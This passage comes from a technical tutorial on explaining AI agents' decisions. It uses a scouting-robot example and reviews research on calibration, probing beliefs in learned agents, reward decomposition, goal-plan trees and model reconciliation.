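| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

The confidence figure made people feel better informed and improved their decisions, but it made them worse at diagnosing the fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who saw the figure relied on it without thinking about where it came from, while the others had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot. A belief may be more useful to the teammate at the door, but the engineer who has to repair the robot needs the observations.

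People in the first study trusted the faulty robot more when it explained itself, but part of what the survey recorded as trust in the robot may have been their sense that they knew when to rely on it. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) looked at 105 people who had worked with that robot. By the third mission, their trust correlated more strongly with how many correct decisions they had made themselves (0.54) than with how often they had followed the robot (0.28). The participants who trusted the robot most had ignored a mistaken recommendation and then followed the next, correct one.

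### Calibration

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the scouting robot is calibrated, about 7.7% of the buildings for which it reports a 7.7% chance of danger should be dangerous. Checking this requires outcomes from many buildings.

Suppose dust on the sensor now makes it miss 60% of dangerous buildings, but the robot's model still uses the old figure of 30%. The false alarm rate hasn't changed. The robot still reports the same beliefs, but they are no longer accurate.

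| Scans | Stated chance of danger | Actual chance of danger | Robot's advice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear | 7.7% | 14.3% | Gear | Gear |
| Two clear | 2.7% | 10% | No gear | Gear |

After one clear scan, the robot's stated belief is wrong by almost half, but this does no harm because the stated and true probabilities are both above the 5% threshold. After two, the stated probability is below the threshold and the true one is still above it. The robot expects a loss of 0.54 from going in without gear, but the true expected loss is 2, twice the loss from the gear and the delay it causes. In 1,000 buildings, 720 would give two clear scans, and 72 of those would be dangerous, while the robot's belief implies that about 19 would be.

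The teammate can't tell from the robot's statement whether its belief is accurate. "There is a 2.7% chance of danger" faithfully reports the belief and, given the stakes, supports going in without gear. Its only defect is inaccuracy, and detecting that takes records. Over 26 buildings with one clear scan, the stated belief predicts two dangerous ones and the true rate nearly four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Over 260 buildings, the figures are 20 and 37, which is much harder to attribute to chance. If the robot also reports its sensor model, a technician can test that model's 30% miss rate directly, without waiting for injuries.

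Calibration alone doesn't make a belief informative. A robot that never scanned and reported a 20% chance of danger at every building would be perfectly calibrated, but it would always advise gear, at a loss of 1 per building. With two free scans and an accurate sensor model, the robot could skip the gear at two-thirds of buildings and reduce the average loss to about 0.69.

### When the true state is outside the model

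A belief state divides all the probability among the states in the model. If the true state isn't in the model, it gets no probability, whatever the evidence.

The scouting robot's model allows for a sensor that makes random errors but not for a dead one. If the sensor has failed and returns "clear" every time, five scans reduce the robot's stated chance of danger from 20% to 0.1%. The real chance is still 20% because the scans contain no information, and more scans would move the stated chance even further from it. If the model had included a 5% chance of a dead sensor, the same five scans would have left the stated chance at 2.1%. That is about twenty times higher than 0.1%, but still low enough for the robot to advise against gear.

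The robot's assumption that repeated scans of a building are independent evidence has a similar effect. If a threat is hidden behind a wall that blocks every scan, a second clear reading may add nothing to the first. The robot will then report a 2.7% chance of danger and advise going in without gear when the chance is still 7.7%.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their faulty robot, and in their 2018 paper they propose adding sensor failure to the model. The robot could then lower its estimate of the camera's reliability each time the camera missed a gunman. This would help with failures that a designer has thought of. For other failures, the listener's best protection is access to the observations. A person who hears that five scans in a row found nothing at a building with gunfire inside will suspect the sensor, even if the robot's model doesn't include that failure.

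### Why this path and not that one?

People who question an agent's decision often have an alternative in mind. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the user propose one. Their example is a robot with a limited battery that searches a grid for a missing person and can also earn small rewards by visiting places of interest. After the search, the user draws the path they think the robot should have taken, and the method compares it with the robot's policy.

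The comparison counts how often each option can be expected to achieve each objective, averaged over everything the initial belief allows. These *feature expectations* are

μ = E(φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)

where φ records which objectives the robot meets at each step and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying each entry of μ by the reward for that objective and adding the results gives the policy's value. For the scouting robot, going in without gear has 0.077 expected injuries and no delay, while gear has no injuries and one delay. The teammate can see what each option offers before any weights enter the calculation.

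In the first of two case studies, finding the person was worth 500 and visiting one place of interest was worth 3. The robot found the person in a corner of the grid. A user who knew this might ask why it hadn't gone straight to the place of interest and then to that corner. In this run, the user's path would have earned a discounted reward of 334, against the robot's 270. But the robot had initially assigned equal probability to every location. Averaged over all of them, its policy had an expectation of 0.731 for finding the person, against 0.296 for the user's path. The user's path had a higher expectation for visiting the place of interest (0.684 against 0.036), but that visit was worth so little that the expected totals were about 366 for the robot's policy and 150 for the user's path.

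The scouting robot could give the same reply when its teammate has put on gear and found the building safe.

In the second case study, the robot had a battery of 12 steps, and the user asked why it had skipped the most valuable place of interest. The answer was that neither path could reach that place before the battery ran low, a constraint the user had overlooked. The robot's policy was also more than twice as likely to find the person (0.550 against 0.241).

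The comparison is somewhat unfair to the user because the robot's policy lets it react to what it observes on the way, while the user's path is a fixed list of moves. A human searcher who saw the missing person would change course too, so some of the robot's advantage comes from denying the user that option. Kraske and colleagues recognise this as a substantial assumption. They also left translating the numbers into plain language for later work and did not test the explanations on people.

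### Reading beliefs out of learned agents

Planners store their beliefs explicitly, while learned agents may encode something similar in their networks' internal activity. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a quantity from that activity. For the scouting robot's policy network, an engineer could run thousands of simulated missions, compute the correct chance of danger each time, and train a probe to predict it. The robot could then report the probe's output as its belief.

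Theory gives some reason to expect success. Each clear scan divides the odds of danger by three, which subtracts a fixed amount from the log odds, so a memory that only adds and subtracts can track them. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear memory can exactly reproduce the belief in logarithmic form when the hidden state changes deterministically.

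What a network learns to encode depends on its task. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) trained networks with memory to estimate Q and measured how much information their internal states contained about the correct beliefs. During training, this information increased for variables that mattered to the choice of action and decreased for irrelevant ones. When the scouting robot is allowed only one scan, gear is the best advice whatever the result, so a network trained on that task might encode little about the danger, in which case a probe would find no belief about it.

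Large language models also encode beliefs about processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 random processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of those states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with an unrelated one, the model's predictions of the next letter became much worse, which indicates that the model was using the original belief.

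Agents that have to act use such information less reliably. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed the internal beliefs of three open-weight language models as they played games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards or strategy. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate about the hidden information than the models' own answers. In a repeated two-player game, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Shifting the internal belief towards a different opponent changed the model's play in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, where chance was 50%, and the effect was weaker in the other games. A robot that reported such a decoded belief might be giving an accurate estimate that had little effect on its decision.

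Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their *belief-action gap* is the expected value an agent loses by taking its actual action instead of the best one under its decoded belief. If the scouting robot believed there was a 7.7% chance of danger and still advised against gear, its gap would be 0.54. In a maze with a key and a locked door, the average gap for a small language model fell from 0.467 when it had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. The probes located the agent less accurately after the reasoning, so better knowledge of its position can't explain the improvement. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

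More capable models may be more coherent, at least in single decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred beliefs from models' behaviour rather than from their internals. They asked a range of models 16 questions about each case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease. The questions asked for probabilities and for decisions under different stakes. For the strongest models, a single inferred number per case predicted the answers well, and one stated probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Some questions made a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies the same 5% threshold as the scouting robot's. The strongest model's thresholds came closest to those the stakes implied, while weaker models often shifted theirs when the same decision was worded as a bet.

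Designers can also build an explicit belief into a learned agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces a network's opaque memory with an estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and the agent uses both to choose actions. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) adds a separate belief component to language models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. An auditor can then flag an agent that votes against someone other than its main suspect. The paper recommends using these beliefs mainly as a baseline for audits, because the agents' actions often didn't match them.

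Training can bring an agent's stated beliefs and its actions closer together. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for hidden objects and wrote down, before each action, which answers were still possible. In one task, an agent that has lifted two of four cups without finding the object should write that two cups remain and then lift another. Untrained agents committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several answers. The researchers then rewarded actions that suited the exact probabilities, which the simulator could compute, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. After training, the agents' notes were a better guide to their actions, but they were not consistently more accurate about where the object was, and when they named a single answer it was often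 wrong.

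## Value estimates as justification

An agent can justify a decision by reporting the return it expects from each option. After one clear scan, the scouting robot could tell its teammate that gear scores −1 and going in without gear scores −1.54. The planner and the Q-learning version of the robot both choose by comparing these two values, so the report is faithful for both. But an agent that always picks the option with the highest value can always quote values in favour of its choice. The robot whose designer mistyped the injury penalty could justify its bad advice the same way.

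The values rank the options and give the margin between them. Gear is better by 0.54 in the units of the robot's reward function. After an alarm, the margin would be 11.73, so a teammate who heard both reports would know that the clear scan made the decision much closer.

### One value, several situations

The figure of −1.54 combines the chance of danger with the penalty for an injury, and other combinations give the same result.

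| Chance of danger | Penalty for an injury | Q(gear) | Q(no gear) | Better choice for someone who counts an injury as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 10 | −1 | −1.54 | Gear |
| 7.7% | 20 | −1 | −1.54 | Gear |
| 3.85% | 40 | −1 | −1.54 | No gear |

A teammate who considers an injury 20 times as bad as the delay should ignore the advice when the chance of danger is 3.85%, because the expected loss from injury is then 0.77 times the loss from the delay. But the robot reports the same two values in every row. A teammate who knows that someone cleared the building an hour ago has a similar problem, because the report contains no probability for them to correct.

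The size of the numbers is also partly arbitrary. If the designer multiplied every reward by 10, the robot would report −10 and −15.4 but still give the same advice after any scan. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) points out that rewards usually express preferences among outcomes and don't measure anything tangible, such as money or time.

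Values are easier to interpret when all the rewards share a familiar unit. If a delivery agent's only penalty is time on the road, it can report that one route should take four minutes less than another, and the driver can check this against a clock. The scouting robot's values can also be converted to time. If putting on gear takes 30 seconds, the margin of 0.54 is worth about 16 seconds, and an injury counts the same as a ten-minute delay. The teammate might well find that unacceptable, but couldn't have seen it in the unconverted values.

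### Splitting value by type of reward

Researchers have found several ways to break a value estimate into parts that people can interpret. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split it by type of reward. They give the example of an agent in a racing game that swerves, either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. A single Q-value can't distinguish these reasons, but separate values for progress and for crashes can. The designer names the types of reward, the agent learns a value Q_c for each type c, and these add up to the usual value:

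Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The scouting robot has two types of reward.

| | Time | Injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No gear | 0 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Gear minus no gear | −1 | +1.54 | +0.54 |

The bottom row is a *reward difference explanation*. In words, gear costs the teammate 1 in time and saves 1.54 in expected injury.

Such a list can get long. The reward function for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison:

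1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action to get a total d.
2. Collect its advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds d. These are the critical advantages.
3. Add up the critical advantages without the smallest one to get a total v. Then collect disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds v. These show why the agent needs every critical advantage to make its case.

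For the scouting robot, d is 1, and the advantage of 1.54 for injury exceeds it. Injury is the only critical advantage, so v is 0, and the delay exceeds that. The explanation therefore contains both reasons, so it is no shorter than the full comparison.

With more types, the method can leave some out. Suppose gear also keeps the teammate's clothes clean (+0.40) and prevents scratches (+0.10), but blocks part of their view (−0.60) and makes noise (−0.05). The disadvantages now total 1.65. Injury alone (1.54) is less than this, but injury and clean clothes together total 1.94. The clean clothes have to be mentioned because the delay and the blocked view total 1.60, which is more than injury alone. The robot can therefore mention injury, clean clothes, the delay and the blocked view, and omit the scratches and the noise.

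Decomposition only partly removes the ambiguity in the original value. The teammate can see that the robot is trading time against safety, but the −1.54 for injury still combines a probability with a penalty. A 3.85% chance of an injury with a penalty of 40 would produce the same table.

The approach is still in use. Saulières counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects, many of them using reward decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes both kinds of explanation in its survey.

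### Making the parts fit together

The separate values have to describe the same future behaviour, or they will add up to a return that the agent can't achieve. An earlier method called HRA updates each part as if its type of reward were the only one. Suppose the scouting robot could scan again after its first clear scan. The best plan would be never to advise gear if only time mattered, and always to advise it if only injuries mattered, with a value of 0 in either case. HRA adds these together and values the extra scan at 0, but the robot can't follow both plans, and the true value is −0.61. If the extra scan carried a penalty of 0.5, HRA would value it at −0.5, while its true value would be −1.11. The robot would therefore scan again, even though advising gear immediately has a better value of −1.

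Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by moving each part Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* value in the next situation s′. For the extra scan, this gives −0.15 for time and −0.46 for injury, which add up to the correct −0.61. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to the right values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the learned ones came very close.

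In the same grid world, an agent trained with HRA stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed that it was putting off taking the treasure, which would end the episode, because it had learned to expect that it could also collect some gold if it waited.

In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the agent's choices near the landing pad to depend mainly on the penalty of 100 for crashing. Instead, almost every decision depended mainly on *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning. These included rewards for approaching the pad and penalties for high speed. The agent landed safely, but its designers would want to know how much it relied on these rewards.

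### Weighting outcomes by how often they occur

Khan and colleagues separate the probabilities from the stakes. They write the value of a policy as

V = Σ λ(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward in state s and λ(s) is the *occupancy frequency*, the expected number of times the agent reaches that state, with later visits discounted. Their method is for problems in which the agent can observe the state, but the scouting robot's single decision fits if an injury counts as a chance outcome of going in. Without gear, an injury has a frequency of 0.077 and a reward of −20.

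The method turns such terms into sentences. One sentence for a course-advising program states that the recommended courses are likely to lead to a completed set of electives "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". A sentence like this doesn't always prove that an action is best, because an inferior action can also lead to some good outcome more often than any other. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of terms that does prove it. They include some terms for the best action and assume the worst about the rest, by replacing each omitted reward with r_min, the lowest possible reward of its type:

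V_E = Σ λr (included terms) + Σ λr_min (omitted terms)

The explanation is sufficient if

V* ≥ V_E > Q(a) for every other action a

where V* is the value of the best action. To keep the explanation short, the method includes terms in order of λ(r − r_min), the amount that each adds over its worst case, and stops as soon as the inequality holds.

Gear has two terms, that the teammate is unharmed (frequency 1, reward 0) and that the teammate is delayed (frequency 1, reward −1). The worst cases are −20 for injury and −1 for time. Including "unharmed" raises V_E by 20, while including "delayed" adds nothing because a delay is already the worst case for time. With "unharmed" alone, V_E is 0 − 1 = −1, which is greater than −1.54, so the proof needs only one sentence, that gear will keep the teammate unharmed.

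The program's sentence may not be enough for the teammate. By default, the program describes an outcome as more frequent than under any other action only if it is at least twice as frequent, though designers can change this threshold. The teammate's frequency of staying unharmed is 1 with gear and 0.923 without it, so the sentence would end "as high as any other action" and omit the difference the advice depends on. The sentence also leaves out the value of going in without gear, which the proof relies on.

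Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's actual estimates for what they omit, instead of assuming the worst. This usually makes their explanations shorter, although for this robot they need two reasons and Khan and colleagues need only one.

The course adviser recommended pairs of electives to students at the University of Waterloo. Its model had 117.4 million states, and its probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Even so, 134 of 182 explanations needed one term and the other 48 needed two. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best choice was nearly as good as the best.

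Khan and colleagues then showed each of 37 students three of these explanations and two written by human advisers. The students understood the program's explanations without further information in 59% of cases, and said they had helped them decide in 71%. They initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of those. When asked what they found most convincing, 57% of students chose the program's and the adviser's explanations together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone. The study didn't test whether students who changed their minds ended up with better courses.

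Most of the remaining disagreements were about things the model left out, such as students' interests and career plans. In a shorter paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't justify the model's probabilities and rewards.

### Splitting value by time

Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, note that value estimates also lose the timing of rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the drone expects these rewards:

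| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both directions bring a total reward of 4 before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because their reward comes sooner. A reader couldn't work this out from the values 3.26 and 3.52 alone, because many sequences of rewards add up to the same value.

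Towers and colleagues obtain the sequence by giving the agent's network a separate output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. They retrained agents that could already play three Atari video games. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, though training was about 10% slower. In a game where each reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward at a given step is also the probability the agent assigns to receiving a reward at that step. An agent playing Space Invaders expected a reward every eight or nine steps, and was more certain about the timing of the next two rewards than of later ones. In Seaquest, comparing firing with waiting showed that firing brought a reward slightly earlier and made no difference afterwards.

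*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits value by both type and time. The system uses several language models to answer questions about a trained agent, such as one that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns each type of reward separately, and another checks the result. The system then simulates what is likely to happen after the agent's action, charts each type of reward over time and describes the chart in words. Because these figures come from a simulation, they can be accurate even if the agent's own value estimates are wrong, but then they won't reveal the error that influenced the agent's choice.

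Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, intended the charts of expected rewards for people who know reinforcement learning well, and used a language model to summarise them for everyone else. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested these summaries in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to pursue four different goals in the game Ms. Pacman and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. With a chart and summary of the next 40 expected rewards, participants were right only 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did best, at 50.5%, with an agent that had learned to lose a life quickly, because it was the only agent with negative rewards and could be identified by the sign alone.

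For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The summaries gave the size and timing of rewards but not their type, so a reward of 1 for eating a dot looked the same as a reward of 1 for eating a ghost. Videos of the agent's past actions in similar situations worked better, with an accuracy of 53.0%.

### Influence predictors

All the methods that split an agent's own value estimate by type or time need access to its rewards or changes to its network. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent unchanged and train extra models alongside it. Each of these *influence predictors* learns from the agent's experience how strongly one source of reward affects each situation. Its estimate U_c moves towards

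|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars remove the sign of the reward, so a high value can mean that either a staircase or the goal is near, depending on the predictor. If a user asks why a robot didn't go up, the system simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. It might then answer that the way up passes close to dangerous stairs.

An experiment with 81 people compared this kind of answer with plain values. Participants watched an agent cross a small map with coloured objects, some of them dangerous, and then predicted whether it would go up or down on two more maps. One group saw the average Q-value of each route, such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down.

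| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Average Q-values | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Heat map of values | 63.2% | 31.6% |
| None | 55.0% | – |

Each group had only about 20 people, and the only statistically significant difference in predictions was between the group shown influence predictors and the group shown no explanation. The experiment therefore can't establish whether plain values help. They might not, because someone who reads 9.84 and 9.66 still doesn't know which objects are dangerous and so has little to apply to a new map. Participants who saw Q-values relied heavily on what the agent had done before.

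Influence predictors are less faithful than the agent's own values. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones, the totals predicted 72% of the agent's actions, and 83% where at least one influence was strong. One likely reason is that each predictor, like each part of HRA, assumes the agent will head for that predictor's source of reward. A route beside a staircase can therefore get a high danger score even if the agent would walk past safely. The match was closer in Crafter, a survival game with many more sources of reward, where the combined predictions differed from the agent's values by about 3% on average.

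### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward decomposition on 124 participants recruited at Oregon State University, none of whom were studying computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of several objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if its own side took damage.

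One group saw bars showing the agent's expected points from each of six types of event, such as destroying an enemy fort or losing a friendly one. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

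The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars took more mental effort than saliency maps alone.

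Better descriptions didn't always mean better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants had tried to consider everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have worked. The bars were most useful when the agent's priorities were surprising. The agent ignored enemy tanks if there was any other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, only 19 participants predicted the attack correctly, and 13 of them had seen the bars.

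### When the values are wrong

The reward bars in this experiment correctly showed the agent's value estimates, but the estimates were inaccurate. Even the values for attacking enemies often included large penalties for damage to friends, although the trained agent never seemed to attack its own side if it had another option. This happened because the agent learned with SARSA, a method that estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random actions it takes to explore. Some of those actions hit friendly targets, and the penalties remained in the estimates after training, when the agent had stopped exploring.

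Q-learning tends instead to overestimate, because its updates use the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose two actions are each worth −1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The higher estimate will be −0.5 three times out of four, so it averages −0.75.

A short run of luck can change the advice. If the Q-learning version of the scouting robot uses a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and currently values going in without gear at −1.5, four safe entries in a row during training will raise that estimate to −0.98. Four entries in a row will all be safe 73% of the time. The robot will then advise against gear and accurately report that its estimated loss is smaller without it.

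This report still explains the advice, and an engineer trying to correct the robot needs to know about the −0.98, but it would mislead the teammate, who wants to know whether to follow the advice. Errors do less harm if they affect all the options equally. If both of the planner's values were 0.3 too high, the robot would report −0.7 and −1.24 and still recommend gear by the right margin. Comparisons between values can therefore be more reliable than the values themselves, although a listener can't tell from the numbers whether the errors cancel out.

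Decomposition makes some errors easier to spot. In the moon-landing simulation, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that an agent trained with HRA had learned large positive values for pure penalties, such as the one for high speed, which should never be above zero. They traced the problem to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. A single total would probably have hidden the error. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the same idea to actor-critic agents, so that designers can find out why training has failed.

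People without technical training can find such errors too, but few do. Eight participants in Anderson and colleagues' experiment remarked that the agent overestimated the harm its own side would suffer. All eight had seen the reward bars, but about 50 others who saw them didn't mention the error.

A positive value for a penalty is clearly a mistake, but −0.98 looks as plausible as −1.54. Someone could detect that error only by comparing the estimate with the actual losses over many missions.

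## Goals, plans and predicted outcomes as justification

An agent can also justify an action by its purpose. People explain most of their own behaviour in this way: Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Such a justification can have three parts, which the scouting robot might express like this after one clear scan:

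- The *goal* is what the agent wants to bring about: "I want you to get through the search unharmed."
- The *plan* shows how the action serves the goal: "You put the gear on first so that you are protected when you go in."
- The *predicted outcome* is what the agent expects to follow: "With gear you will lose half a minute. Without it you have a 7.7% chance of injury."

The goal alone does little to support the advice, because the robot has the same goal after two clear scans, when it advises going in without gear. The plan shows that gear contributes to safety, but not that it is worth the delay. Only the predicted outcome lets the teammate compare the options, and the teammate still has to weigh an injury against a half-minute delay.

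### Reading reasons off a goal tree

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their goals explicitly. Programmers write one or more plans for each goal and specify the conditions under which each plan is available. Together, the goals and plans form a *goal-plan tree*. Some goals in the tree branch into alternatives, and the agent picks one, while others branch into steps, and the agent carries out all of them. Each branch ends in an action.

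Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, but only when she is there. The shop has good coffee that costs money. To answer "why did you do that?", the method starts at the action, climbs the tree and collects reasons of three types:

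- *Desires* are the goals above the action. The method skips any goal that merely offers a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- *Beliefs* are the conditions that made the action possible, and the unmet conditions that ruled out alternatives.
- *Valuings* are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

Suppose the agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. Ann is out, but the agent has money and could have borrowed a card. If someone asks why it got its own card, the method returns six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

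If a user asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the method can drop every reason that applies to both cards. The agent could get kitchen coffee with either card, so the method drops the reasons for choosing the kitchen. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and prefers to use it. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the method considers every other action the agent could have started with and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them.

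The desires and beliefs are faithful because they come from the tree that the agent runs. A valuing such as "I prefer kitchen coffee" is weaker because it only restates the choice. The method infers the preference from the fact that the agent chose the kitchen when the shop was available. Winikoff notes that designers can add the effects of each option to the tree, which lets the agent say what makes one option better.

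How much the agent can justify therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the tree. If the scouting robot's tree lists gear and no gear as available options, the robot can only report that it prefers gear. If the programmer attached the condition "chance of danger below 5%" to going in without gear, the robot can report that this condition failed.

### Testing contrastive answers

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to find out how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped increasing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

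Winikoff then recruited people online and analysed 104 of 161 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot (p = 0.009), and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). In two of the six scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly. They felt they understood the system better in only one scenario, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups gave their explanations similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

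When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive version explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people who had never considered tossing the pancake received an answer to a question they weren't asking.

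In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff speculates that explanations can reduce trust if they are too long or complex.

Both systems were trustworthy, so the study can't show whether contrastive answers would also raise trust in a system that was wrong. The analysis also excluded 27 people because their short and long answers about trust disagreed. Trust was the main outcome, so excluding them could have affected the comparison.

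### Causal links

If the scouting robot drives back to the van, its teammate may not see what this has to do with searching a building. A planner can answer with *causal links*. Each link connects a step that makes a condition true to a later step that needs the condition:

| Step | Condition it makes true | Step that needs the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the gear | The gear is at the door | Put on the gear |
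| Put on the gear | The teammate is protected | Enter the building |
| Enter the building | The teammate is inside | Search the rooms |

The robot explains a step by following the links from it to the goal: "I'm fetching the gear because you need it at the door to put it on, and you need to be protected before you go in." If no chain of links connects a step to the goal, the plan doesn't need that step. The links also show what must not happen between the steps they connect. For example, the teammate can't take the gear off to squeeze through a gap on the way to the door. Winikoff's method uses the same relation to shorten explanations. An agent that buys coffee at the shop doesn't mention being at the shop, because its own earlier step took it there.

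Causal links show why a plan needs a step, but not why the agent chose that plan. The plan of going in without gear has a shorter causal chain that is just as complete. Simple causal links also treat the effects of each step as certain, so they cannot represent a 7.7% chance of injury.

### Correcting the listener's model

A good plan can look wrong to someone who has different information. In *model reconciliation*, the agent compares its model of the task with the listener's and looks for a small set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the listener's model too. The agent justifies the plan by telling the listener those corrections.

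Suppose the teammate agrees with the scouting robot about the penalties but has three other numbers wrong. They think 13% of buildings are dangerous, while the robot's figure is 20%. They also think the sensor misses 5% of dangerous buildings rather than 30%, and raises a false alarm at 30% of safe ones rather than 10%. After one clear scan, the advice to wear gear looks wrong to them, because the chance of danger calculated from their numbers is well below the 5% threshold.

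| What the robot corrects | Teammate's chance of danger | Does gear look right? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | No |
| Miss rate | 6.0% | Yes |
| Miss rate and false alarms | 4.7% | No |
| Miss rate and initial estimate | 9.7% | Yes |
| All three | 7.7% | Yes |

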